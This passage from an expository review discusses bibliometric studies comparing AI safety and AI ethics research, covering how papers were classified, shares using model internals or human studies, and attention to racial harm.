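Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, looked at the content of papers instead of their authors. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract, all accepted by ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, which gave them 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
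| Include a human study | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Include an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mention harm to people or groups in the abstract | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Interpretability was the largest subject in safety, with 761 papers. Only 31 ethics papers were mainly about explanations for affected people, and another 70 were about contesting decisions or getting them changed. Two percent of the abstracts on interpretability mentioned harm to people or groups.

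These counts also depend on how papers were classified. Silva and Oduro told the models to classify research on how networks represent information or reason as safety, even if it studied a toy network, so work on the network that adds numbers modulo 113 counts as safety research. Explanations aimed at affected people went under ethics. Explainable AI for narrow or already deployed models, which includes many of the methods a lender might use, went into a separate class with work on reliability. The counts of 761 and 31 therefore leave out much of the research on explanation.

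Silva and Oduro's collection included 344 papers that Roytburg and Miller's earlier study had classed as explainability. Silva and Oduro's models put 44.5% of these under reliability, 19.2% under safety, 18.3% under ethics and 18.0% under general machine learning. The two studies agreed much more about ethics, where 81.1% of the matched papers kept their label.

The rule of counting interpretability as safety may also account for much of the gap in the use of model internals. The 37.6% of safety papers that analyse internals comes to about 820 papers. If these include all 761 interpretability papers, only about 59 of the other 1,421 safety papers analyse internals, or 4%, which is not far from the 2.2% in ethics.

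The gap in human studies is harder to explain away. Even if none of the interpretability papers included a human study, leaving them all out would raise the share of safety papers with one from 1.1% to only 1.7%. The lack of human studies is a weakness in research meant to help people understand models. In the apartment experiments, showing people a model's weights could make them worse at catching its mistakes, which nobody could have learned by studying the model alone.

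Errors in the coding could still affect these figures. A second language model agreed with the first about a paper's general subject area 85% of the time. When the two models disagreed about one of the labels behind the main findings, one of the researchers decided, keeping the original label in 96 of 131 cases. Nobody checked for papers that both models misclassified in the same way. The models also read only titles and abstracts, so they would miss any human study mentioned only in the body of a paper.

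Both bibliometric studies omit journals and company reports, where researchers on each side publish important work. Anthropic used its own website to publish its account of how Haiku adds numbers, and Wachter and colleagues published their proposal for counterfactual explanations in a law journal.

Silva and Oduro are mainly interested in whose harm counts as a safety problem. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in their abstracts, and none name Black communities. They acknowledge that most research on social bias counts as ethics under their definitions, so they also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race, however they were classified. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety. One of the few safety papers to discuss race at any length presents an interpretability method for image generators and uses it to analyse bias.

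### Work that crosses the divide

The two communities overlap in where they publish. In Silva and Oduro's data, 97.1% of safety papers and 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at the same seven conferences on machine learning and language. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, one of whom works at the UK AI Security Institute, published their strict definition of mechanistic interpretability at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society that both studies treat as a venue for ethics research.

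Some alignment writers have also adopted Lipton's taxonomy when introducing interpretability to their colleagues. They list contestability alongside safety as a reason for wanting interpretability, and give COMPAS as an example of a system whose decisions people need to be able to challenge.

Roytburg and Miller suggest that ethics researchers could use mechanistic interpretability for the audits they call for, and that safety researchers could borrow methods for involving the public when they decide which values a model should follow. The first idea has a precedent. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first use of activation patching on neural networks to two papers from 2020, although Nanda's guide credited the method to the ROME paper of 2022. In one of the 2020 papers, Jesse Vig and colleagues used it to find which parts of a language model were responsible for gender bias.
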